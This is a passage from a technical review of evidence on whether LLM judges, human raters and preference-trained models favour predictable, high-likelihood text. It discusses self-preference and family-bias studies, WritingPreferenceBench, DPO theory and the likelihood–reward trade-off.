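$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

Apart from a constant, the sum is the KL divergence between π and the distribution proportional to the denominator. A KL divergence is never below zero, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best possible π is therefore proportional to π<sub>ref</sub>e<sup>r/β</sup>. Substituting the reward with its typicality term gives the result that Zhang, Yu and colleagues derive:

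$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

With an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.1, the power is 6. Suppose a base model chooses among three equally good jokes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Raising each probability to the sixth power and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives 0.952, 0.044 and 0.004, so the trained model would tell the first joke about 95% of the time.

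But the measured α does not fit this formula directly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated it from log-likelihood per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-likelihood of the whole text. If people respond to likelihood per token, the reward term for an answer of n tokens is α/n times its total log-likelihood, and the power becomes

$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta n}$$

With the same α and β, the power is 6 only for a one-token answer, and it falls to 1.5 for ten tokens and 1.05 for a hundred. A power of 1.05 can still matter, because long texts differ a lot in total likelihood. If two 100-token answers differ by 0.2 nats per token, they differ by 20 nats in total, and the extra 0.05 in the power multiplies the odds in favour of the likelier answer by a further factor of 2.7. This favours typical text, but far less than a sixth power would.

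The derivation also assumes that training reaches the best possible distribution and that nothing else affects variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, gave four instruction-trained models programming problems and compared how similar each model's solutions were to one another with how similar human solutions were. The ratio ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models' solutions were more varied than people's and others' were less varied.

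### When raters reward originality

Rating instructions can determine whether predictability raises or lowers a text's score. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. Its four-point scale reserves the top score for genuine creativity and gives the next score to competent writing that is "predictable and lacking in originality". Raters who follow this scale should mark some predictable texts down.

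The researchers wanted pairs that differed in style and originality, with no obvious errors in either text. They constructed them as follows:

1. Two writing instructors outlined tasks in 51 categories, from poetry to advertising. An LLM expanded the outlines into full prompts, which both instructors checked.
2. Twenty models each wrote five texts per prompt.
3. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the texts for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the prompt.
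4. Trained annotators scored the remaining texts.
5. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not very different.

The length matching may have been loose, since the preferred English texts varied in length about three times as much as the rejected ones. Still, these pairs are a harder test than pairs in which one text contains an obvious mistake.

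Fourteen LLM judges chose the human favourite in 53.9% of cases on average, when guessing would give 50%. Four reward models that output only a score averaged 52.7%. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a reward model that writes out its reasoning before deciding, had the best result, with 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese.

The paper's abstract attributes the 81.8% to reasoning reward models in general, but the other two reasoning models reached only 56.8% and 62.5% in English. The paper also describes the simple reward models and LLM judges as no better than chance, which is true of only some of them. One simple reward model reached 62.6% on 1,200 English pairs and the best judge reached 68.7%, both far too high to be luck. Two of the simple reward models have almost identical English results in every genre, so the published table probably contains a copying error.

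The differences between genres are also unreliable. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that there were only 11 or 22 pairs. One reward model was right on 18.2% of them and another on 81.8%.

WritingPreferenceBench shows that judges' preferences were a poor substitute for human preferences in this kind of writing. If a confidence score matched the preferences of one of the weaker judges on these pairs, that would be almost no evidence about whether it matched readers' preferences. The benchmark did not measure likelihood, so it can't show directly that raters preferred improbable texts.

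#### Have newer judges caught up?

The judges in *Beyond Correctness* were models from 2025 or earlier, such as Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, so the 53.9% average may not reflect how current LLM judges perform. When judging summaries, larger models from 2026 usually agreed with the human majority.

In a newer test on fiction, however, an LLM judge favored the reasoning model's stories much more often than people did. The judge, tested in the study of psychological depth, combined three models, including Qwen3.5-397B from 2026. The researchers chose the combination that best matched human ratings of an older set of stories, with a correlation of 0.64. On the new pairs, it preferred the reasoning model's story 98.3% of the time, while those stories received only 55.2% of the human votes.

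Those two percentages are not directly comparable. If 55% of readers preferred the reasoning model's story in every pair, a judge that always predicted the majority would choose that story 100% of the time. The two DeepSeek models provide clearer evidence of a mismatch. Readers gave the reasoning model, R1, only 42.9% of their votes against V3, but the judge preferred R1 in 95% of pairs.

The 95% interval for how often readers preferred R1 runs from 27% to 58%, so readers in general may not prefer V3. But even 58% is far below the rate for the judge, which almost always chose R1. The judge's preferences partly followed sentence length, which may partly explain the mismatch. The older stories also differed more in quality, so a judge could match people's ratings of them and still fail on closer comparisons.

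### How strong is the preference for likely text?

For ordinary chat requests, people moderately prefer the more predictable answer. If differences in perplexity and in human preference are jointly normal, the same-prompt correlations of 0.31 to 0.46 in *Artificial Hivemind* mean that people on average prefer the more predictable answer in about 60–65% of pairs. The HelpSteer estimate implies about 60% when one answer has twice the perplexity of the other. The two results are similar partly by coincidence, because the HelpSteer figure depends on how far apart the two perplexities are.

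Both figures probably overstate how much people prefer familiar text for its own sake, because likely text tends to be clearer, more fluent and better in other ways. Raters were also asked about helpfulness or overall quality, and someone who wants a complete, clear answer has little reason to object that it is conventional.

The preference for likely text disappeared by most measures for the chat answers whose ratings varied most. It reversed for the most probable GPT-2 continuations, where more likely text was often repetitive. Raters looking for originality might also prefer less likely text, but neither *Beyond Correctness* nor the study of psychological depth measured this. *Artificial Hivemind* used only 50 prompts and reports its correlations for all of them together, so it can't show whether people want more predictability in an advertisement than in a poem.

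## Do LLM judges reward text they find predictable?

People moderately prefer predictable answers, so an LLM judge that matched their preferences would too. But judges may prefer predictable answers more strongly than people do. If a judge favours a text because the judge itself assigns the wording a high probability, its verdicts will agree with a model's probabilities even where neither tracks quality.

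### Comparing judges with people on the same answers

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a Chatbot Arena dataset of 33,000 dialogues. Each dialogue has a person's query, answers from two models, and a human vote for one answer or for a tie. The judges were models that had also written some of the answers. The comparison worked as follows:

1. The judge read the query and both answers, explained its reasoning and named a winner. Its score for answer A was the probability it gave to the letter A, divided by the total for A and B.
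2. The judge repeated the comparison with the answers in the opposite order, and the researchers averaged the two scores.
3. The researchers computed the perplexity of each answer under the judge, given the query, and grouped the pairs by the difference between the two perplexities.
4. Within each group, they compared how often the judge chose answer A with how often people did.

Wataoka and colleagues could compute perplexities for six of the judges, all small open chat models from 2023. According to the main text, five of the six clearly favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and StableLM was the exception. A figure caption lists Dolly as a second exception. Four judges (two sizes of Vicuna, Koala and a Pythia model) followed perplexity more closely than people did. So did several newer Llama models, which were tested only as judges because the dataset had no answers from these models.

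To test whether judges prefer predictable text simply because they wrote it, Wataoka and colleagues separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from the rest. At the same difference in perplexity, win rates were similar in both groups for every judge except Dolly and StableLM. Each judge also assigned lower perplexity, on average, to its own answers than to other models' answers. The researchers concluded that judges favour their own answers because they favour any text that is familiar to them.

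A judge can follow perplexity more closely than people do without being biased. Human votes contain errors, which weaken their correlation with anything associated with quality. If predictable answers are better on average, a judge that made fewer errors than a single voter would choose them more often than voters do. This explanation is unlikely for a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, which probably made more errors than people, but it could apply to the stronger Llama models.

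### GPT-4 and the bias formula

Wataoka and colleagues also measured how much each judge favoured its own answers. Their formula compares how often the judge agrees with people in two situations:

$$\text{bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{people prefer own}) - P(\text{judge picks other} \mid \text{people prefer other})$$

GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its answer (0.945), but in only 118 of the 278 pairs where they preferred the other model's answer (0.425). The difference of 0.520 is the largest among the eight judges.

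The same counts suggest a much smaller bias. GPT-4 picked its own answer in 2,012 of the 2,238 pairs (89.9%), while people picked GPT-4's answer in 87.6%. The formula gives a large value partly because GPT-4's answers were usually better than its rivals'.

Suppose one model's answer is better in 90% of pairs. A person and an LLM judge each identify the better answer 90% of the time, with independent errors and no favouritism. When the person prefers the stronger model's answer, the judge agrees 89% of the time. When the person prefers the weaker model's answer, the person is wrong half the time, so the judge agrees only 50% of the time. If the judge is the stronger model, the formula gives it a bias of 0.39, the difference between these two rates, although it has none.

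Wataoka and colleagues could not test whether perplexity explains the bias of GPT-4, the judge with the strongest apparent self-preference. They could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they left both out of the perplexity analysis.

### Summaries and stories

Earlier evidence comes from the expert-rated news summaries in SummEval. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, grouped the summaries by the rating that GPT-4 or the experts had given, then averaged the perplexity in each group. They computed perplexity with an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. These are the averages for coherence (GPT-4 gave no ratings of 1):

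| Coherence rating | Summary perplexity, rated by GPT-4 | Summary perplexity, rated by experts | Article perplexity, rated by GPT-4 | Article perplexity, rated by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

Summaries that GPT-4 rated highly were much more predictable than those it rated poorly. The experts also tended to give more predictable summaries higher ratings, but this tendency was far weaker.

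The article columns show that GPT-4 gave higher ratings to summaries of predictable articles, while the experts did not. Part of GPT-4's preference was therefore unrelated to how well the summary was written. Every system summarised the same 100 articles, so no system could gain by choosing predictable ones, but a pooled correlation between perplexity and GPT-4's ratings would still include this difference between articles.

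Averages for the summaries given each rating also depend on how often a judge uses that rating. Stureborg and colleagues report that experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 for factual consistency, while GPT-4 often gave lower scores. If a judge gives few 5s, the summaries that get them are a more select group and will differ more from the average in any feature related to quality, even if the judge weighs that feature exactly as people do.

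*Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) measures this more directly. It subtracts the human score from the judge's score and correlates the difference with the text's likelihood. A positive correlation means the judge overrates likely text and underrates unlikely text, compared with people. Judges built on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B both showed this bias. Reducing it often brought the judges' scores closer to people's, which suggests part of their preference for likely text was a mistake.

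For fiction, judges and readers seem to differ more. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 short stories by people and 100 by five language models. Human readers and an LLM judge rated the stories for creativity and ten related qualities without knowing who had written them. The human readers gave slightly higher ratings to stories with lower perplexity. The strongest correlation was -0.23, for effectiveness.

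The judge's ratings on all 11 qualities fell as the story's perplexity under the same model rose. The correlations were weak for surprise and creativity but moderate for originality and novelty, so the judge tended to rate a story as more original when its wording was easier for the judge to predict.

These correlations may partly reflect whether a human or a model wrote each story. The judge gave every model-written story a perfect 5 for creativity, originality and four other qualities. Because those ratings don't vary, any correlation with perplexity on these six qualities must come from differences among the human stories or between the two groups. For example, the judge might have scored human stories lower because they were less polished, and those stories might also have been less predictable. Readers rated the two groups similarly for creativity, with averages of 3.16 for human stories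 and 3.27 for model stories.

### Other reasons a judge might favour likely text

LLM judges tend to favour long answers, which also tend to have lower perplexity per token. Later words in an answer are often easier to predict because the model has more context. Wataoka and colleagues did not hold length fixed, so some of the judges' apparent preference for predictable answers may be a preference for long ones.

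Differences in real quality are harder to rule out as an explanation for why judges prefer predictable text. A confused or ungrammatical answer is both improbable and bad, so a judge should mark it down. Comparing judges' preferences with people's helps separate quality from predictability, but a judge can also notice real faults that a human voter misses.

Judges may also reward a style they share with the writer. In one of Wataoka and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that it could not see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. The human voter preferred the direct answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may reward answers that follow its own policies, such as stating its limitations first. Such an answer would probably also have low perplexity under GPT-4, even though the judge would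 be rewarding adherence to the policy rather than predictability.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that LLM judges favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 distinguished its own news summaries from those of people and two other models with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and the better a model became at this, the more it preferred them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the number of vowels, followed the same trend.

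In another test, Panickssery and colleagues told the judge who had written each summary, sometimes with the names swapped. On XSum, a dataset of BBC news articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. The wording had not changed, so its predictability cannot explain why their preferences reversed when the names were swapped. However, there was no clear reversal on CNN/DailyMail, and judges don't normally see such labels. Self-recognition and predictability could also both explain why judges prefer their own text, since a model might recognise its text because it finds it probable.

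### Does predictability account for the judges' biases?

Three studies from 2026 measured predictability alongside another bias to see how much of that bias predictability could explain. The first, *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), found that most judges favour English answers over equivalent answers in other languages, and tested whether this was because English text has lower perplexity.

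One study compared an LLM judge's preference between two answers with the difference in the answers' log-perplexity. It used multiple-choice questions in 15 languages, which have known correct answers, unlike most open-ended text. For the judge M-Prometheus-14B, the correlations were about -0.3 to -0.4. If the relationship is linear, perplexity explains only about 9–16% of the variation in the judge's preferences.

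Adding the answer's language to the statistical model explained more of the variation, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. For the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a preference for low perplexity does not fully explain language bias.

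This conclusion depends on perplexity being a good measure of familiarity across languages, which is doubtful. Models often split words from less common languages into many small pieces, and the later pieces can be easy to predict even if the word is unfamiliar. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that differences in phrasing add noise to their perplexities, which makes the other variable appear to explain more than it does.

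#### Grading against a checklist

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studied judges that decide whether an answer meets individual yes-or-no criteria. For programming problems, each criterion was a unit test, so the researchers knew which answers had failed. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the average rate for unrelated models' failures, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed 77.8% of its own failures and 57.9% of the others', a ratio of 1.34.

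If familiarity caused self-preference, the ratio should be close to 1 when the judge's own answers and the others' have similar perplexity. Pombal and colleagues sorted all the answers into quarters by their perplexity under each of nine open judges, then recalculated the ratio within each quarter. In the quarter with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was 1.48 for code (95% interval 1.10–2.61), 1.03 for health advice (1.01–1.06) and 0.94 for an instruction-following test (0.89–1.03).

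The evidence against familiarity as the explanation for self-preference is strongest for code, though the interval there is wide. On health advice, there was hardly any self-preference left to explain, and the verdicts counted as correct came from a vote among five LLM judges. Sorting answers into quarters also leaves differences in predictability within each quarter. Nearly all of a judge's own answers were in the lowest quarter, and they may still have been more predictable than the other answers there.

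Self-preference was related to both the length of an answer and whether the judge recognized it as its own. On code, the ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own answers and 5.32 for the longest quarter. It was 1.88 for answers that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it did not.

#### Judging models from the same family

Judges may also favour other models from their own family, which share much of their training. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge compared answers it had written itself.

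Awuni and colleagues held the writer fixed and compared the judges, which avoids the problem that inflates GPT-4's figure in Wataoka and colleagues' formula. This matters because Qwen's answers were the strongest, so any competent judge, including Qwen, should choose them often. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Across the four model families, this difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. A cruder method, which compares one judge's support for different families, gave Qwen a bias of 16.0 points and Yi almost none, whereas holding the writer fixed gave 7.6 points for both.

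Awuni and colleagues measured the probability the judge assigned to each answer. Answers from the judge's own family had a mean log-probability of -0.69 per token, against -1.38 for other families, which corresponds to perplexities of about 2 and 4. They added this measure to a logistic model that already controlled for each family's overall strength, the answer's length and similarity of style.

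The coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. For two otherwise evenly matched answers, the original coefficient raises expected support from 50% to 57.4%, while the reduced one raises it to 52.9%. A likelihood advantage of one standard deviation separately raised expected support from 50% to about 53.6%.

The 61% figure does not establish that familiarity causes that share of family preference. Awuni and colleagues warn that coefficients in logistic models can change when researchers add a variable, even if that variable explains none of the original effect. A shared cause, such as similar training data, could make an answer both more probable and more appealing to the judge. The likelihoods also covered only the first 400 characters of each answer.

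Answer quality may explain part of the likelihood effect. The statistical model controlled for each family's overall strength, but not for differences in quality between individual answers. In a separate check on 248 pairs, Awuni and colleagues also controlled for the verdict that two human annotators had agreed on. The family coefficient barely changed, from 0.370 to 0.382, so quality as those annotators judged it did not explain the family preference. They did not report the same check for the likelihood coefficient.

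### Does training make judges prefer predictable writing?

All these studies tested finished models, so they cannot show when a preference for predictable text develops. The training that turns a base model into an assistant might make its writing more predictable and also make it reward predictable writing as a judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* by following two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through training.

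In both families, a base model goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it imitates example answers, and then direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. OLMo-2 has a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The researchers used the model from each stage both to write stories and to judge them.

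#### The models as writers

Each of the seven models wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, and Nik Khah and Bahreini kept 1,389 after removing 11 empty outputs. They measured predictability by the average negative log-probability per token, which they call surprise. To avoid having a model score its own family's writing, they scored OLMo-2's stories with Zephyr's base model (Mistral 7B) and Zephyr's stories with OLMo-2's base model.

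The scoring model received the writing prompt before each story. In an earlier version it received no prompt, so the first few words of every story were hard to predict. This made short stories look unpredictable. One output consisted only of the word "Silence" and scored 6.2 nats per token, about three times the average for a base model's stories.

Training made both families' writing more predictable, as the second column of this table shows. The other columns describe the same models as judges.

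| Model | Surprise of its stories | Slope as a judge | 95% interval for slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 1.915 nats per token | -0.057 | -0.12 to -0.01 |
| OLMo-2 after SFT | 9.2% lower | -0.048 | -0.11 to 0.01 |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | 7.0% lower | -0.064 | -0.16 to 0.03 |
| OLMo-2 final | 7.7% lower | -0.069 | -0.18 to 0.03 |
| Zephyr base | 2.105 nats per token | 0.024 | -0.01 to 0.06 |
| Zephyr after SFT | 24.9% lower | 0.023 | -0.02 to 0.08 |
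| Zephyr after DPO | 24.0% lower | 0.076 | -0.03 to 0.20 |

Zephyr's perplexity fell from about 8.2 to 4.9 after SFT. In both model families, nearly all of the change came with SFT, before the models were trained on any preferences.

Nik Khah and Bahreini also scored each family's stories with that family's fully trained model and subtracted the base model's score. A negative difference means that the stories were easier for the trained model to predict than for the base model. By this measure, familiarity kept increasing after SFT. For OLMo-2, the difference was 0.434 for the base model's stories, -0.121 after SFT and -0.567 after DPO. The order was the same for all ten prompts in both families. The stories from the first and last stages are a less reliable test because one of the two scoring models generated them, and a model's own text is easy for it to predict.

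#### The models as judges

Each judge compared 200 pairs of stories written by the other family, 20 pairs for each prompt. The researchers showed the judge both stories and an unfinished sentence about which response was better, then read the probabilities it gave to A and B as the next token. They averaged the results over both orders of the stories. They used this method instead of asking for a written verdict because base models don't reliably follow instructions.

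They then fitted the judge's probability of choosing story x over story y:

$$p_x = a + b\,(s_x - s_y) + c\,(\log \ell_x - \log \ell_y)$$

Here s is a story's surprise and ℓ is its length. The slope b shows how the judge's choice changes with surprise when length is held fixed, so a negative slope means the judge favours the more predictable story. For the slopes in the table, s comes from the base model of the family that wrote the stories.

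The slopes did not become clearly more negative, as they should have if training made judges favour predictable writing. OLMo-2's slope barely changed, from -0.057 to -0.069, and Zephyr's rose. Only the interval for OLMo-2's base model excludes zero.

OLMo-2's base judge has a slope of -0.059 when its own base model is used to measure surprise. The two stories in an average pair differ in surprise by 0.45 nats per token. At that slope, the judge would give the more predictable story a probability of roughly 52.6% instead of 50%.

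A shift this small can still change a fair number of verdicts if many comparisons are close. When this judge was asked which story was more creative, its probabilities had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. If the spread was similar when it was asked which story was better, and the probabilities followed a bell curve around 50%, a shift of 2.6 points would change the winner in about 7% of average pairs.

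The study also can't rule out that training increased the preference for predictable stories. For OLMo-2's final judge, the 95% upper bound on any increase was 2.7 points in an average pair and 4.9 points in a pair with an unusually large difference in surprise. The judge's original preference could therefore have doubled without the study detecting it.

#### Scrambled stories

A model that could not judge stories at all would also have a slope near zero, so Nik Khah and Bahreini gave each judge 60 pairs, each made up of a story and the same words in random order. A judge passed if it chose the real story at least 80% of the time. Asked which text was better, all seven judges passed, scoring 88% to 100%. The prompt accidentally read "The more better response is", but the two SFT judges also passed with the correct wording.

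When the question used the word "creative", both base models still passed, but every trained judge failed. Most of them usually chose whichever text came first. Zephyr's SFT judge chose the scrambled text in 87% of pairs, perhaps because it treated "creative" as meaning unusual. So the wording of the question can determine whether a judge rewards or penalises improbable text.

Training changed other tendencies more than it changed the preference for predictability. When judging which story was better, Zephyr's preference for longer stories and OLMo-2's preference for shorter ones both grew stronger. When judging creativity, OLMo-2's judges became much more sensitive to the order of the stories.

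#### How far the result extends

The two stories in each pair came from different training stages. Stories from later stages are more predictable, so a preference for predictable text is hard to separate from a preference for other changes that training makes. When the researchers also controlled for the difference in stage, the slope for OLMo-2's final judge became slightly positive. They therefore claim only that training did not noticeably increase a preference for predictable text, and not whether these judges prefer such text overall.

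The two researchers tried to create pairs of stories from one Zephyr model that differed in predictability but not in quality. Asking the model for an improbable story didn't make its stories less predictable. Raising the sampling temperature did, but at least one of the resulting stories contradicted itself. Choosing less predictable stories from ordinary samples also produced some that made no sense. The researchers rated eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. An LLM judge that also preferred the more predictable stories might only be penalizing incoherent ones.

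The main experiment had no human ratings, so it can't show whether the judges favoured predictable stories more than readers would. It used only ten prompts and 7-billion-parameter models, which are far smaller than the leading models now used as judges. It also measured the effect of assistant training, while Wataoka and colleagues measured how fully trained judges differ from people. Both results could be correct if judges acquire most of their preference for likely text before assistant training.

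### How much of the agreement could be shared bias?

No study has directly measured how much of the agreement between likelihood and an LLM judge comes from a shared bias. Human ratings of the same texts would allow an estimate. Suppose likelihood L and a judge's scores J are related only because both reflect quality as readers see it. Their correlation should then be

$$r_{LJ} = \frac{r_{LH}\; r_{JH}}{R}$$

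where r<sub>LH</sub> and r<sub>JH</sub> are their correlations with human ratings H, and R is the reliability of those ratings. Any correlation above this value is agreement that readers do not share.

*Artificial Hivemind* found that perplexity scores, with lower perplexity counted as a higher score, had an average correlation of 0.36 with people's ratings of chat answers. The best LLM judge score had a correlation of 0.43 with those ratings. If the average of 25 ratings had a reliability of 0.9, shared quality would produce a correlation of only 0.17 between perplexity and the judge. The study doesn't report the actual correlation between them. If it were 0.35, the middle of the range that Zhou and colleagues found for multiple-choice answers, about half of it would be agreement between perplexity and the judge that readers don't share.

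For the stories in Tutone and colleagues' study, the share is probably larger. Perplexity was only weakly related to readers' ratings, and the judge's rank correlation with readers on human-written stories never exceeded 0.31. Unless the readers' ratings were very unreliable, the quality readers perceived can explain only a small part of the moderate correlation between perplexity and the judge's originality ratings. Small judges like those in Nik Khah and Bahreini's study may agree little with likelihood, which would leave little to explain.

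Besides a bias towards familiar text, the remainder could reflect length, formatting, or real merits that the judge detected but readers missed, such as factual accuracy.

Using a judge from a different model family would remove only part of a shared bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini compared which stories training had made more familiar to the final OLMo-2 and Zephyr models. The results for the two models were closely correlated (0.68 for OLMo-2's stories and 0.80 for Zephyr's), even though the models were trained from different base models.

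## How does training on human preferences change the link between probability and quality?

In theory, preference training raises an answer's probability according to how much people prefer it, but the final probability also depends on how likely the answer was before training. The trained model's most probable answers are therefore not necessarily the ones people like best.

### The preference is in the ratio

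The ideal trained model follows the formula behind Zhang, Yu and colleagues' analysis of typicality bias:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here r is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model π<sub>ref</sub>, and Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. The starting model may be a base model, but more often it has already learned to imitate example answers. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

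$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so only the log-ratio of trained to starting probability can affect which answer is better.

Suppose β is 1. Answer A has a log-likelihood of -10 under the starting model and a reward of 3, while answer B has a log-likelihood of -12 and a reward of 5. The two numbers add up to -7 for each answer, so the trained model is equally likely to write either, although B has the higher reward. We could not tell from the trained model's likelihoods alone which answer people prefer.

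A weaker penalty makes likelihood follow reward more closely. If β is 0.1, B's reward advantage of 2 adds 20 nats to its log-probability relative to A's, and the trained model is about 66 million times as likely to write B as A.

DPO uses this relation to train without a separate reward model. It treats the log-ratio as the reward, and for each pair of a preferred answer y<sub>w</sub> and a rejected answer y<sub>l</sub> it minimises

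$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). The loss falls when the log-ratio of the preferred answer rises relative to that of the rejected one. Neither answer has to reach any particular probability.

### The trade-off between average likelihood and average reward

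Tan and colleagues used the formula for the ideal model to prove a trade-off. Suppose the model writes N answers. As N grows, their average log-likelihood under the trained model settles near a constant, the negative of the model's entropy. Since the trained log-likelihood is the starting log-likelihood plus r/β, minus a constant, it follows that

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_n) + \frac{1}{\beta N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r(y_n) \approx \text{constant}$$

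The probability that the sum differs from the constant by ε or more is at most V/(Nε²), where V is the variance of a single answer's log-likelihood under the trained model. If that log-likelihood has a standard deviation of 20 nats, the sum for a sample of 40,000 answers will differ from the constant by 1 nat or more at most 1% of the time. For transformers, the design behind most modern language models, Tan and colleagues prove that this probability shrinks exponentially as N grows. So if one large sample has a higher average starting likelihood than another, its average reward should be lower.

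To test this, they used a version of Llama 2 7B trained with reinforcement learning to be helpful. It generated two answers to each of 1,000 prompts at each of 25 sampler settings, which combined methods such as nucleus sampling with five temperatures. They took each answer's log-likelihood from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and its quality score from the reward model used in that training.

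Likelihood and reward had a positive rank correlation of 0.38 across individual answers. Tan and colleagues then built 2,000 large samples for each setting by drawing repeatedly from that setting's 2,000 answers. The correlation between the samples' average likelihood and average reward was -0.93, another case of Simpson's paradox. Higher temperatures gave samples with lower average likelihood and higher average reward.

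#### Where the reversal comes from

The figure of -0.93 reflects differences between the 25 settings. Each sample contained 200,000 draws from the same 2,000 answers, so samples from one setting had almost identical averages. The 50,000 samples therefore amount to about 25 separate points.

Random samples from a single setting would not produce a reversal. When answers are drawn independently from one distribution, the averages of large samples have exactly the same correlation as individual answers. This is consistent with the proof, because both averages, and therefore their sum, become nearly constant as the sample grows. The trade-off becomes visible only when something shifts the averages, as temperature did here. But changing the temperature also changes the distribution of answers, and with it the constant. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that samples taken at different temperatures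 will fall on one line, although they nearly did in the experiment.

Two supporting results are weaker than they look. In a simulation with 1,000 artificial texts, the correlation was -0.92, but Tan and colleagues had spread the samples over a range of average likelihoods and included only those whose sum was near the constant. For a DPO model based on Mistral 7B, the correlation was -0.97, but the quality score was the ratio of the trained model's probability to the starting model's. Because the starting probability is in the denominator, some negative correlation is built in.

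The main experiment also measured quality with a reward model's scores rather than human judgments. The 0.38 figure for individual answers pools 1,000 prompts and uses total log-likelihood, which depends on length. It can't show whether the more probable of two answers to the same prompt tended to have the higher reward.

### How people can still prefer likely text

People moderately prefer chat answers that a base model finds likely, even among answers they rate as equally correct. This may seem to contradict the trade-off, but reward can rise with starting likelihood across all possible answers and still fall with it among the answers a trained model writes. Here are four possible answers to one prompt, with β equal to 1:

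| Answer | Starting log-likelihood | Reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | -10 | 3 | -7 |
| B | -12 | 5 | -7 |
| C | -20 | -1 | -21 |
| D | -22 | 1 | -21 |

Across all four responses, likelihood and reward have a correlation of +0.79. But the trained model is about 1.2 million times as likely to write A as C, so in practice it writes only A and B. Of those two, the less likely one has the higher reward.

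The formula for the ideal model also gives a general condition. For any set of answers to one prompt,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\log \pi_{\text{ref}},\, r) = \mathrm{Cov}(\log \pi^*,\, r) - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\beta}$$

If the trained model's likelihood is unrelated to reward, as it is for A and B, the starting model's likelihood must be negatively related to reward. The starting model's likelihood can correlate positively with reward only if the trained model's likelihood rises steeply enough with reward to outweigh the last term.

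The reward itself depends on how people choose. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, treat a rater's taste as a probability distribution p* over texts. In the simplest version, the rater picks A over B with probability p*(A)/(p*(A) + p*(B)). Ideal DPO training then produces a model proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; p^*(y)^{1/\beta}$$

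If raters' taste already favours familiar text, this product counts familiarity twice, as in the typicality-bias formula. But raters might choose according to how far their taste for a text exceeds its starting probability. If they correct for starting probability as the DPO formula does, training reproduces p* exactly.

Dumoulin and colleagues also simulated raters with language models, whose preferences depended heavily on whether likelihood was normalised for length. One simulated rater was trained only on long sentences. When it compared sentences by total probability, it still chose short ones over long ones about 97% of the time. When it used length-normalised likelihood, it chose the short ones only about 5% of the time.

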